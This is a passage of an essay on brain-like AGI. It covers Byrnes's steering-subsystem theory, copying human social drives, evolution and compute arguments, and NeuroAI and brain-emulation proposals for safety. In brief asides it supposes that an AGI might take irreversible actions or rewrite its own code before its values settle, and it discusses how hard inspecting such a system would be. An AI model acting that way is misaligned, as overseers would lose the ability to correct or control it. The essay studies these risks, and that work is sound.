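In 2016, before Byrnes's series, Marblestone made a similar proposal. He suggested that evolution gave the brain many highly specific cost functions, which train different parts of the cortex in what the animal's species needs to learn. A cost function measures how badly a system is doing, and learning reduces it. A language model spends most of its training reducing one cost function, its error in predicting the next token.

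Survival and reproduction alone would be useless as training signals, because an animal that learned only from dying would learn too late. Evolution had to supply intermediate rewards, such as those for warmth, play and exploration. These signals can also build on one another. Marblestone describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that starts with an innate detector for one object setting another in motion. The cause is usually a hand, so the detector's output can train the system to recognise hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so recognising hands, combined with an innate face detector, can train the system to judge where someone is looking. That skill helps a child attend to the same things as its parents and imitate them.

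This would require less genetic information, because genes would need to encode a motion detector and a face detector but not a description of a hand.

### Evidence for and against the division

Some of the best evidence for elaborate training signals comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons fire according to whether a note came out closer to the memorised version or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. So the brain can compute a reward by comparing a sound with a memorised one, and can turn that reward off when the social situation changes. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre called the mushroom body, roughly as one would expect if separate signals trained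 separate predictors.

Studies of the hypothalamus also fit the theory. Marblestone cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard that identified neurons in mice that produce the unpleasant state caused by isolation, which drives the mice to seek company. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found another circuit that helps control mating. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone takes this as a sign that most of the brain's species-specific detail evolved there. That is plausible, but those regions also regulate breathing, temperature and hormones, which might need many cell types whether or not the regions help train the cortex.

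All of this supports the existence of a steering system, but it is much weaker evidence that the cortex starts without knowledge, which is the claim other researchers dispute. In his summary of the 2026 revision, Byrnes lists his likely opponents, including evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. Other researchers compare the newborn cortex to an AI model that evolution has already pretrained. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly agrees with Byrnes that the cortex learns from scratch, and cites a 1991 paper by Morton and Johnson on how newborns respond to faces. An early preference for faces shows that some innate detector exists, but it doesn't by itself show that the cortex lacks one.

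The boundary between the two subsystems is also less clean than their names suggest, because neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem change with experience too. Byrnes answers that lasting change isn't always learning from scratch. A video game, for example, stores and constantly updates a player's health and inventory, but it doesn't build up a model of the world. This seems right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because change in the brainstem no longer counts as evidence against it.

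Marblestone connects the theory to the idea that the cortex has a fairly uniform structure that can learn almost anything. Schierwagen argued against reverse engineering partly because researchers had not found a basic circuit that every part of the cortex repeats. That failure also counts somewhat against strong versions of the uniformity idea. Byrnes's view doesn't require a uniform cortex, because different areas could have different architectures and still begin without knowledge. A better test of his view would be to record from the cortex of newborn animals before they have seen a face or a predator. Selective responses to either would be evidence against it, unless the brainstem could already have trained them.

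If Byrnes is wrong about the brain, an engineer could still build a machine with a blank learner and a set of fixed drives, but the human brain would no longer be evidence that such a design can produce general intelligence.

### Choosing goals or copying drives

The developers of a brain-like AGI must decide what its Steering Subsystem will reward. Byrnes thinks it would need a few drives to learn well, such as curiosity early in training and perhaps an innate pull towards human speech. Social drives such as compassion seem to be optional, so developers could leave them out and still get a capable machine. He points to people with psychopathic traits, who may understand the world and carry out elaborate plans without caring much about anyone.

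*Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* describes two ways to fill the gap. One is a "controlled AGI", where the designers decide what the machine should want and try to make it want that. The goal might be to invent a better solar cell without disastrous side effects, or to do whatever its owner asks. They would choose the reward function accordingly and perhaps inspect the machine's internal states to check the result.

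To build a "social-instinct AGI", designers would work out the innate drives behind human social and moral feeling, edit them, and install them in the machine. They wouldn't know exactly what the machine would come to want. Their confidence would come from knowing how its goals formed, since a similar process leads people to behave altruistically at least some of the time.

Byrnes thinks researchers should pursue both controlled AGI and AGI with social instincts, because nobody knows whether either will work. He is somewhat more hopeful about social instincts, since nature has no example of a controlled general intelligence. Researchers can also combine the two approaches. A machine with a narrow assigned task might have social drives as a safeguard, and the designers of a social-instinct AGI would still want to inspect it.

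The 2026 revision is more sceptical that inspection could be a complete solution. A brain-like AGI would keep learning as it worked, so its inspectors would have to keep pausing it to analyse millions of changing entries in its model of the world, while a careless competitor could let its own AGI run without a break. The revision gives more prominence to "reward function design", the study of which rewards lead to which motives. Both routes depend on it, and nobody can yet write a reward function that would reliably make a brain-like AGI care whether people live or die.

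### Circuits that nobody has mapped

Researchers would have to find human social drives before they could copy them. Byrnes wants hypotheses that name particular groups of cells and what they compute, and experiments that trace or silence those cells. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding and human social instincts* explains that progress is slow partly because the hypothalamus is small and lies deep in the brain, where scanners show little detail. Experimenters can study it closely in rodents, but a rat's social instincts may differ from a person's. Far more research goes into the cortex, and Byrnes has noticed that the neuroscientists who think most like AI researchers are especially drawn to it.

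He would prefer the opposite order, with researchers understanding social drives long before anyone works out how the cortex models the world, because a working copy of the cortex without those drives could be dangerous.

Even with much more research, a copy of the brain's social circuitry would probably be incomplete. Byrnes suggests that we might realistically hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social behaviour, though these figures are only illustrative. The missing part could still matter a great deal if it included circuitry that restrains another drive.

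### A different body and a different childhood

If a machine were exactly like a human, its designers could predict its behaviour from how people behave. For any other machine, they need a theory of how drives and experience combine to form a person's values, and Byrnes compares that theory to a textbook nobody has written yet.

The body is one difference between an AGI and a person, but Byrnes doesn't think general intelligence requires a normal human one. He cites the Irish writer Christopher Nolan, who was quadriplegic all his life, and adds that engineers could supply a virtual body or virtual hormones if these turned out to matter. They probably would matter for copied social drives. In his account, Anna can register Tom's distress because a predictor has learned from her own distress. A machine that had never been in anything like pain would have no such signal to learn from, so its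 designers might have to give it a substitute for pain before it could respond to anyone else's.

Crude detectors also depend on an animal's usual surroundings. Goslings follow the first suitable object they see between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. That object is nearly always their mother, but without her they will follow a boot or a box. Similarly, a face detector that works well in a village might lead an AGI raised on video to sympathize with cartoon characters and advertisements.

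Many people suggest raising the AGI in a loving family, but a child responds to kindness as it does partly because of innate drives, and a machine without them would not respond in the same way. Byrnes points out that people have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees like this, sometimes with gruesome results. In 2017, Jilk and colleagues proposed that engineers first install human-like social instincts and then have a family raise the AGI. Byrnes thinks this would probably work but might be impractical. If a brain-like AGI could run 1,000 times faster than a person, it could go through 20 years of experience in about a week. Adding 5,000 hours of conversation at human speed would extend that to about seven months, although several copies could talk to different people at once and pool what they learned.

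He suggests that the AGI might learn mostly by watching people, perhaps in sped-up videos with labels showing whom to admire. This may not be enough, because people also learn from what happens when they hurt someone, and a viewer can't change what happens in a video.

The effects of a good childhood might not last. Grown children often drop their parents' habits after a few years in a distant city, and an AGI that keeps learning in the real world could likewise lose its early values. In the 2026 revision, Byrnes starts by assuming that innate drives and the adult environment matter more in the long run than the childhood environment. He qualifies this because an AGI might take irreversible actions, or rewrite its own code, before its early values had time to change.

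### The same circuit can produce cruelty

Human social drives are not all kind. In the formula for Anna's reward, changing Tom from a friend to an enemy changes the sign of f. If f is −0.8 and everything else stays the same, his distress gives her a reward of +0.4. *Social drives 1* divides the rewards from this one proposed circuit into four kinds, according to how Anna regards the other person and whether that person is thinking about her:

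| | The other person is thinking about Anna | The other person is not thinking about Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Approval: she wants to be liked and admired | Sympathy: she wants the friend to be happy |
| Enemy | Provocation: she wants to pick a fight | Schadenfreude: she enjoys the enemy's suffering |

Designers would presumably want to keep the top row and remove the bottom one. Byrnes now thinks that schadenfreude and compassion are separable, so an engineer could turn one down and the other up, possibly beyond the human range. In the rough formula, this could be as simple as never letting f fall below zero. But he expects side effects and calls the situation "a bit of a mess". One might be that a machine that could not see anyone as an enemy would be less inclined to stand up to a bully. Other kind and unkind drives may be impossible to separate.

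Sympathy also causes trouble even without spite. Anna finds a friend's suffering unpleasant, and she can end the unpleasantness by helping him, but she might instead look away, persuade herself that he is fine, or come to think of him as unimportant, as an enemy, or as not quite a person. Byrnes thinks people do all of these things. Sympathy can also motivate someone to make others happy against their will, for example by slipping an antidepressant into a person's drink.

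In Byrnes's view, people mostly resist temptations such as looking away from suffering partly because they want others to admire them. That desire also drives much status-seeking, so an engineer might naturally want to leave it out of an AGI. Without it, the AGI might be less vain but more likely to look away from suffering.

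## Whether capable machines need the brain's design

Evolution produced human intelligence without planning it, through random mutations that became more common when they helped animals reproduce. Engineers can plan ahead, borrow ideas and drop a bad design halfway, so it seems they should be able to produce general intelligence too. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, because birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary physical means, and if evolution could do that, people can probably do it before long.

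The human brain proves that general intelligence is possible. But Chalmers's conclusion is about how hard it is to produce, and we can infer little about that from one success unless we know how many attempts failed.

### How lucky was evolution?

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare two possibilities. Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or it might take so much luck that only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces it. Either way, anyone who wonders about this lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

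Whether our own existence is evidence about that luck depends on a disputed point in philosophy. Suppose that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. Heads would certainly have put you in the first ten rooms, and tails had only a 1% chance of doing so, so

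P(heads) = 1 / (1 + 0.01) = 100/101

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more people in them. Tails therefore starts out 100 times as likely as heads. Learning your room number cancels this advantage, so the answer is one half.

The Self-Indication Assumption favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, so strongly that almost no biological evidence could outweigh it. Shulman and Bostrom admit that some people will object to settling an empirical question this way. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, our existence isn't evidence of whether intelligence evolves easily, so the evidence has to come from other parts of the evolutionary record.

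Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, provides some evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Any observers will find that intelligence evolved in their own lineage, but they won't necessarily find it in others. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, are even more impressive. One called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without being trained to. So it is probably not extremely hard for a crow's abilities to evolve from a simple nervous system.

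This only partly answers the objection. A crow's brain may use algorithms that don't scale up to human intelligence, just as a chess program can't be scaled up to write novels. All these animals also inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and the evolution of neurons might have been a fluke. No other lineage has reached the human level, though that may be because the first species to get there tends to crowd out the rest.

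Timing provides some evidence about that last stretch. Imagine that human evolution required n "hard steps", each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the lucky planets that complete all of them within T years, the fraction that finish by an earlier time t is about

(t/T)ⁿ

Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce human intelligence and may have had another 1.1 billion habitable years left. If intelligence requires seven hard steps, about a fifth of the planets that evolve it in time would do so as early as Earth did, compared with fewer than one in a billion if it requires a hundred. Under the same model, it is very likely that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If the model is roughly right, an ape's brain didn't need a long series of very unlikely changes to become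 a human one.

The argument therefore gives moderate support to the idea that engineers can build an AGI. It gives no reason to think that they must copy the brain, or repeat the process that made it. Repeating that process would be absurdly expensive. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any time, counting insects and all other animals. Simulating each with 1,000 operations a second, and squeezing a billion years into one, would take

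10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations a second

or about 10²¹ times what the world's most powerful supercomputer could manage when they were writing. An engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the endless contest between parasites and immune systems, but nobody knows whether that would make the search 10⁵ times cheaper or 10²⁵ times.

### What engineers have borrowed

Engineers have taken important ideas from the study of brains and animals, but they have usually adapted them loosely. If intelligence required the brain's design, progress in AI should have depended on following biology closely.

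Convolutional networks, which transformed image recognition, are probably the clearest case. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the view. Other cells respond to the same edge anywhere in a slightly larger area. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with alternating layers modeled on the two kinds of cells, and by the end of the decade Yann LeCun and his colleagues had trained a similar network to read handwritten digits.

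Such a network slides a small grid of weights across the image to detect the same pattern everywhere. On an image of 28 × 28 pixels, a 5 × 5 grid uses 25 weights to produce a map of 24 × 24 outputs. Giving every connection between a pixel and an output its own weight would take about 450,000. The layers resemble those of the visual system, but the brain can't share weights this way, because two patches of cortex can't use the same synapses. LeCun also trained the network by backpropagation, which passes the error backwards through the layers to work out how much each weight contributed to it. Researchers still debate whether brains do anything equivalent.

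With temporal-difference learning, the algorithm came before the discovery in the brain. Richard Sutton developed it in the 1980s, drawing on psychologists' models of how animals learn to expect rewards. The learner keeps an estimate V of how much reward will follow from each situation, and corrects it by the error

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward that has just arrived and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose that a monkey receives juice (r = 1) without warning. It expected nothing, so δ = 1. Once it has learned that a light predicts the juice, it expects 1 when the juice is due, and δ falls to 0. If the juice then fails to arrive, δ = −1. In the 1990s neuroscientists realised that the dopamine neurons Wolfram Schultz had recorded in monkeys followed this pattern. They fired at unexpected juice, then at the light instead, and fell silent when the promised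 juice didn't come. Sutton had borrowed from studies of animal behaviour, and neuroscientists later used his equation to make sense of neurons.

Experience replay, in which a learning program stores its experiences and trains on them again, also began as an engineering convenience. Long-Ji Lin used it in 1992 because new experiences were hard to gather. Two years later, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that hippocampal cells that were active together while a rat explored were active together again while it slept. DeepMind's Atari-playing program, which later made replay famous, drew stored moments at random because successive frames of a game are so alike that learning from them in order tends to go wrong. Rats instead often replay whole routes in sequence, at high speed and sometimes backwards, which may serve different purposes.

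### The transformer and the bitter lesson

The transformer, the design behind most current language models, owes even less to neuroscience. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 for machine translation. For every token in a text, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query q of one token with the key kⱼ of each token it is allowed to look at, and gives that token a weight

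aⱼ ∝ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the lists. The weights add up to 1, and the output is the average of the values, weighted accordingly. In "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", a trained network can give "trophy" a large weight when it processes "it".

The designers called this operation attention, a word from psychology, but they didn't model it on a brain circuit. During training, a transformer can process every token of a long passage at once, which suits graphics chips. A person hears words one after another and can't keep thousands of them in mind for exact comparison. *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), The Transmitter's introduction to an interview with the neuroscientist David Sussillo, says that AI and neuroscience have diverged. It suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and that neuroscience may still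 lead to insights for AI in the long term.

Sutton drew a general lesson from such history in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of the problem into their systems. This helped at first, but progress stalled, and general methods that could use more computation overtook those systems. Sutton named two such methods, search and learning. He called the lesson bitter because researchers enjoy building in what they know, and he advised them to build in methods of discovery and leave out what people have already discovered.

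The usual reply is that architecture and objectives still matter. Even in vision, one of Sutton's examples, the winning networks kept the built-in assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears in an image. People also designed the transformer, which became dominant partly because it makes good use of extra computation. More computation improves a system only at what its objective rewards. Adam Marblestone's proposal to study the brain's training signals is compatible with all this, since a better training signal would make the same computation more useful.

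So the bitter lesson is a good argument against copying the brain in detail, at least for someone who only wants a capable machine. It is a weaker argument against borrowing a general learning principle from the brain, which could also benefit from more computation. The lesson is also based on several decades in which computation steadily became cheaper, so it can't show that computation will always be the cheapest thing to add.

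### How much a child hears

People learn language from far fewer words than current models do. A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 95 million by age 13. Meta trained Llama 3.1, the model family Centaur was made from, on about 15 trillion tokens. A token is typically about three quarters of an English word, so that is about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times the child's total. Entrants in the BabyLM competition, which was set up to study this gap, train language models on roughly as many words as a child hears.

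The comparison is unfair to the models in some ways. A child also sees and handles things, and can ask questions, though sight can't be essential, because children who are blind from birth learn to speak well. A child's brain also starts with whatever evolution built into it, within the limits of what a genome can hold. And a language model needs text to learn subjects that a 13-year-old doesn't know, such as tax law in forty countries. Still, a ratio as large as 100,000 suggests that the brain uses some principle of learning that developers haven't found, or has some head start that they haven't reproduced.

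The gap matters most where data is scarce. A developer can buy more computing power to get more out of the world's text, but cannot buy long-term records of a new disease.

### Twenty watts

In *Creating Intelligence*, Overmann (2026) contrasts the human brain's power use of about 20 watts with the megawatts that clusters of AI chips consume. But a cluster may be training a model or serving many people, so a fair comparison must treat learning and thinking separately.

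Over 20 years of growing up, a brain uses about

20 W × 20 years ≈ 3,500 kilowatt-hours

Meta reported about 7 million chip-hours for training the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, on chips that draw up to 700 watts. That comes to 4.9 million kilowatt-hours before cooling, about what 1,400 brains use in 20 years. Today's leading models probably took much more energy to train.

However, developers can copy a trained model at almost no cost, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. Llama's training energy divided among a million users is about 4.9 kilowatt-hours per user, enough to run a brain for ten days.

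Answering a question takes far less energy. In 2025 Google put the median text request to its Gemini assistant at 0.24 watt-hours, which is what a brain uses in about 43 seconds. Someone who needs five minutes to write the same answer uses more energy than that in the brain alone. But Google's figure is for short requests. An AI agent that works for hours on a hard problem may use thousands of times as much, which could easily be more than a person would use on the same problem.

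The brain shows that general intelligence can run on 20 watts, but engineers may be able to save power without making a machine think like a person. Overmann notes that at any moment 99% or more of the neurons in a population are silent, and that brains compute where they store information. Ordinary chips use a lot of energy moving data between memory and processor. Chips that avoided this could in principle run algorithms quite unlike the brain's.

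### Learning on the job

Developers usually freeze a language model's weights after training. The model can still use the text in its context, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. It is like a new employee who arrives every morning with an excellent education and no memory of the previous day. This is why GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage when Hendrycks and colleagues tested it.

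Developers partly make up for this with software that keeps notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise at how badly its GPT-5.6 Sol model did on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The score tripled after the company let the model retain its earlier reasoning and turned on compaction, which condenses old material to make room for new. The model then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

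That is strong evidence that some apparent failures of reasoning were really failures of memory, and that engineers can fix them without changing the network. But even perfect notes won't teach someone to ride a bicycle, because some skills take many small adjustments that nobody can write down. A system that relies on notes also has to find the right one at the right moment, from a collection that grows every day. Brains store new experience by changing their own connections, usually without losing much of what they already know, whereas networks that keep training on new material tend to overwrite the old. Replay is one way to limit this loss.

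### Where capability stands

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes as a test of adapting on the fly, is a better guide to flexible learning than an exam whose subject matter is in the training data. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026, at a cost of $26,000. That result used the Standard harness, software that lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter described earlier. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of economically valuable work, although OpenAI defines AGI by such work.

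Newer models have come out since, and rankings disagree about which is best. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65. But IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) shows Gemini 4 Carbon first and Fable 5.2 eighth in late November on Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. Arena is weaker evidence of ability because it measures what people prefer.

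None of these systems has a brain's design. Together they show that a machine can do a very wide range of intellectual work without one, including work on puzzles it has never seen. They don't show that the same approach will work for everything people can do.

### What might be missing

LeCun thinks it won't. In his view, text records too little of the physical world, and a model that only predicts text will never understand that world as well as a cat does. He wants systems that learn mainly from video and other sensory data. They would predict what happens next in an abstract form, without guessing every pixel, and use those predictions to plan. This is close to how Byrnes thinks the cortex works, but LeCun's proposal requires a type of learning and not copying any brain circuit.

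Sutton is also dissatisfied with language models, even though many people cite his essay in support of them. He objects that they learn mostly by imitating what people have written, and thinks that an intelligent system should keep learning from the results of its own actions. Reinforcement learning during training partly meets this demand, but models still mostly stop learning once they are in use.

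*Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of the case. It argues that models built on predicting tokens lack causal reasoning, persistent memory and grounding in the physical world, and that scaling alone can't remove these limitations because they are architectural. It cites models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are now well out of date. One of its examples also suggests that the limits of a model's architecture are hard to separate from the limits of how it is used. The same network, GPT-4, solved 4% of a set of number puzzles when it reasoned in a single chain, and 74% when a program let it explore several lines of reasoning and back out of bad ones.

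The claim about physical grounding has held up better than the claims about reasoning, though robots are improving too. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Sorting parts is much easier than running a household, where a robot has to deal with stairs, pets and wet floors.

Overmann makes the most direct case for returning to the brain. Like François Chollet, he judges intelligence by how readily a system picks up new skills, and he thinks children are as intelligent as adults by that measure. His alternative to a conventional network represents each idea as a small set of active neurons and stores associations by switching individual connections on. It can recall a whole item from part of it, and it learns without backpropagation. The core algorithm takes about 50 lines of code, which he regards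 as a strong sign that it is biologically plausible. Its length doesn't show this, since many short programs have nothing to do with brains. His argument that such a system would reach AGI more cheaply than scaling is a forecast from small models, and it would be much more persuasive if the method could learn a new game as quickly as a child.

More evidence may not bring the two sides together soon. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. Different definitions explain only part of this disagreement.

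### A planner that uses a cognitive map

A project at Graz University of Technology in Austria borrows more closely from the brain. Wolfgang Maass, Yukun Yang and their colleagues published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, and it starts from the idea of a cognitive map. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) explains that neuroscientists first used this term for how the hippocampus represents physical space. They now have evidence that the hippocampus and connected regions also arrange abstract things, such as the structure of a task, so that related experiences lie close together.

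An earlier model from the same group shows why a map helps with planning. *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan* (Stöckl, Yang and Maass, 2024) trained a network to predict its next observation from its current one and its chosen action. Each synapse changed according to local information, as synapses in a brain presumably do. The resulting map gave the network the approximate direction of distant goals.

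A toy version has only two dimensions. Suppose that the network represents its situation as the point (0, 0) and its goal as (4, 3), and that it has learned that one action moves it by (1, 0) and another by (0, 1). Multiplying each movement by the remaining distance, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results gives

(1, 0)·(4, 3) = 4 and (0, 1)·(4, 3) = 3

so the first action makes more progress. The network doesn't need to work out the whole route. If the goal changes to (0, 5), the scores become 0 and 5, and it picks the other action without any retraining. The real maps have many more dimensions, which gives the network room to represent problems that have nothing to do with physical space. Stöckl and colleagues report that this simple rule worked almost as well as the best planning algorithms that calculate a full route in advance.

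Always taking the step that points most directly at the goal can lead into a dead end. The 2026 planner therefore adds two more ideas from the brain. According to Graz University of Technology (2026), it generates possible next steps at random, much as a person might imagine several options, and follows one that leads towards the goal on its map. It also breaks information and plans into reusable parts. The team tested it on navigating a two-dimensional space and an abstract space with more dimensions, and on building and taking apart a silhouette made of blocks. It could adapt to changed situations without retraining.

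The researchers say their planner uses much less energy than large neural networks, but arranging blocks is a far smaller job than a language model does, so the two totals aren't comparable. A fairer test would give both systems the same planning problems and measure the energy each needs to reach the same success rate. Maass calls the work relatively early, and the team doesn't present it as a rival to language models. The intended uses are robots and other low-power devices, and Columbus Post reports that the team is working with engineers at Intel and an American startup to put the algorithms on chips. Conventional planning programs can also move blocks, so the project doesn't show that a capable machine needs a cognitive map. But if the approach scales to harder problems, a robot might be able to plan on a small battery, without using a data centre.

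## Whether building human-like AGI is desirable

Today's leading models became very capable without the brain's design, so capability alone is a weak reason to copy people. Safety may be a better one. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, make this case in a long roadmap for neuroscientists and funders. Their basic argument has three premises:

1. People are the only known agents with general intelligence.
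2. People usually cope with unfamiliar situations, cooperate with one another, and work out what someone means when the words are unclear.
3. These abilities come partly from the brain's structure and the way it learns.

If all three are true, copying the sources of these abilities might make an AGI safer.

The first premise is harder to accept now than in 2024, because some researchers now call language models AGI. But the argument doesn't need it, because people are still the general intelligence we have the most practice dealing with. The second premise needs the word "usually", because people also wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation, as Mineault and colleagues concede. I expect sceptics to challenge the third premise most, since much good behaviour depends on things outside the brain. People obey laws, care about their reputations, and are rarely strong enough to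 ignore everyone else. A machine with a brain's design might face none of these constraints.

They therefore advise against copying a whole person, even one as admired as Gandhi. Identical twins can lead very different lives, so a faithful copy of a good person might still turn out badly in new surroundings. They would rather copy particular strengths, such as reliable perception and the ability to understand other minds.

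### Eight proposals from neuroscience

Mineault and colleagues assess eight proposals, many of them at an early stage:

| Proposal | Support so far | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Copy how the senses process information | Image networks trained partly on animals' neural recordings resist interference better | Most studies compared them only with unprotected networks |
| Model an animal's brain activity and behaviour together, in a virtual body | A network that moved a virtual rat like real rats developed activity similar to theirs | The direct route to safer AI is narrow |
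| Simulate a brain from its wiring | The fly model predicts feeding and grooming | A human version is many years away |
| Write human-like reasoning as programs that handle uncertainty | Such programs already model some kinds of human thinking | Human data and suitable tools are expensive |
| Train AI on brain data | Speech models improved at tasks involving meaning | Nobody has clearly shown a safety benefit |
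| Train AI in stages modelled on evolution | Animals rarely make errors like taking a cow on sand for a camel | Researchers had yet to build the training platform |
| Infer what the brain's learning rewards | Songbird studies have traced one such signal | Different goals can fit the same brain data |
| Use neuroscience methods to inspect AI | Similar methods revealed curve detectors in an image network | AI researchers may already have adopted the useful ones |

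The best evidence concerns perception. A change too small for a person to notice can make an image network label a chihuahua a microwave, and an attacker could exploit this. Such changes don't fool people, so researchers have tried training networks to match recordings from animal brains as well as to name images. One network learned to match the activity of about 8,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex, and its accuracy on noisy images rose by 22.5%.

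Mineault and colleagues tested whether this could compete with ordinary defences in a simulation where a "teacher" network, already hardened against attacks, stood in for the brain. They trained "student" networks on a simple digit-recognition task, then attacked them. With the smallest training set, students that learned only from the teacher's answers scored 45%, and those that also matched its internal activity scored 62%. Students trained on doctored examples, the usual defence, scored 68%. Combining the two methods added at most one more point, about as much as developers could gain by doubling their computing power. In a test on photographs, the benefit of matching the teacher shrank and then disappeared as the team added noise to the teacher's activity, and real brain recordings are very noisy.

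There is much less evidence about values. Moussa and colleagues trained speech models on brain scans of people listening to stories, and the models got better at tasks that depend on meaning. An attempt to train language models on scans of people making moral decisions found no benefit, possibly because it had too little data. Behaviour is also a cheaper source of data than brain scans. Speech conveys about 39 bits a second, whereas one of the better systems for reading text from brain scans recovers about 7 and needs an expensive scanner. Brain data is therefore most likely to be worth the cost when people can't or won't explain what they are doing.

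Inferring the brain's goals from its activity is harder still. In one study, a model trained to predict the next word and a model trained to translate German into English predicted the brain responses of English speakers equally well. The listeners weren't translating German, so a good match doesn't reveal the brain's goal. Anyone trying to infer human values from brain recordings would have the same problem.

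Mineault and colleagues call many of the proposals speculative and worry that neuroscience is too slow. The number of neurons that electrodes can record at once doubles about every 5.2 years, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. At those rates, after a decade electrodes could record about four times as many neurons, and AI would use at least 4,000 times as much computing power.

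### An uploaded person as a safe AGI

The argument for emulation is that it would copy a person's values without anyone having to infer or understand them. It assumes that a faithful emulation starts with the original person's values, that some people have good enough values to trust with great power, and that those values would survive as the emulation became more capable. If these assumptions hold, uploading the right person would produce an AGI that wants roughly what a good person wants.

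Nick Bostrom gave three reasons in 2014 for expecting emulation to be a safer route to AGI than the alternatives. Each has a fairly obvious reply:

| Reason | Reply |
|---|---|
| People have long experience of predicting other people, and an emulation would understand them too | People may be unable to follow an emulation that thinks much faster than they do |
| An emulation would inherit human motives and values | It would also inherit aggression and the desire for power |
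| Emulation needs huge investments in scanning, so others would see it coming and could prepare | Crude emulations might speed up work on better ones |

The case can withstand these replies, because an emulation only has to be safer than whatever AGI people would otherwise build. But the replies do make the third assumption, that good values would survive, look doubtful. An emulated person could copy themselves, edit their own mind and perhaps outlive everyone they knew. Nobody has been in that position, so a lifetime of decent behaviour is limited evidence of how someone would act in it. Copying errors could also alter the person's character, and might leave the emulation in something like permanent drunkenness.

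Supporters suggest several uses for a good emulation. It could work on making other AI safe. If emulations did the work that companies want from AGI, governments might find it easier to ban other kinds of AGI. Engineers might also gradually improve an emulation into a superintelligence with human values. A review posted with *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* adds that another AI could study an emulation to infer what people value.

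AGI will probably arrive before any of this is possible. Early emulations would also run at roughly human speed and cost thousands of dollars for each hour of human work, so they could hardly replace AI in the economy. Improving an emulation safely might be harder than improving an ordinary AI, whose makers can choose its architecture and inspect every part. Researchers studying human values can already ask billions of living people and use language models trained on a great deal of moral argument.

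Emulation would be most useful if governments stopped other AGI work and the ban held long enough for someone to build one. Even then, research done beforehand might not help much. Suppose that the ban has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, that an emulation would take T months to build, and that earlier research would save Δ of those months. The head start matters only if the ban would otherwise collapse during the months saved, which has a probability of about

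h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). One rough guess is that $100 million spent before AGI would save only 0.3 months, because advanced AI could quickly redo most of the work. With T = 12, the chance that the money makes the difference is then at most

0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

A head start of three months would raise the maximum to about 10%, so the conclusion depends heavily on that guess.

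### The danger of partial success

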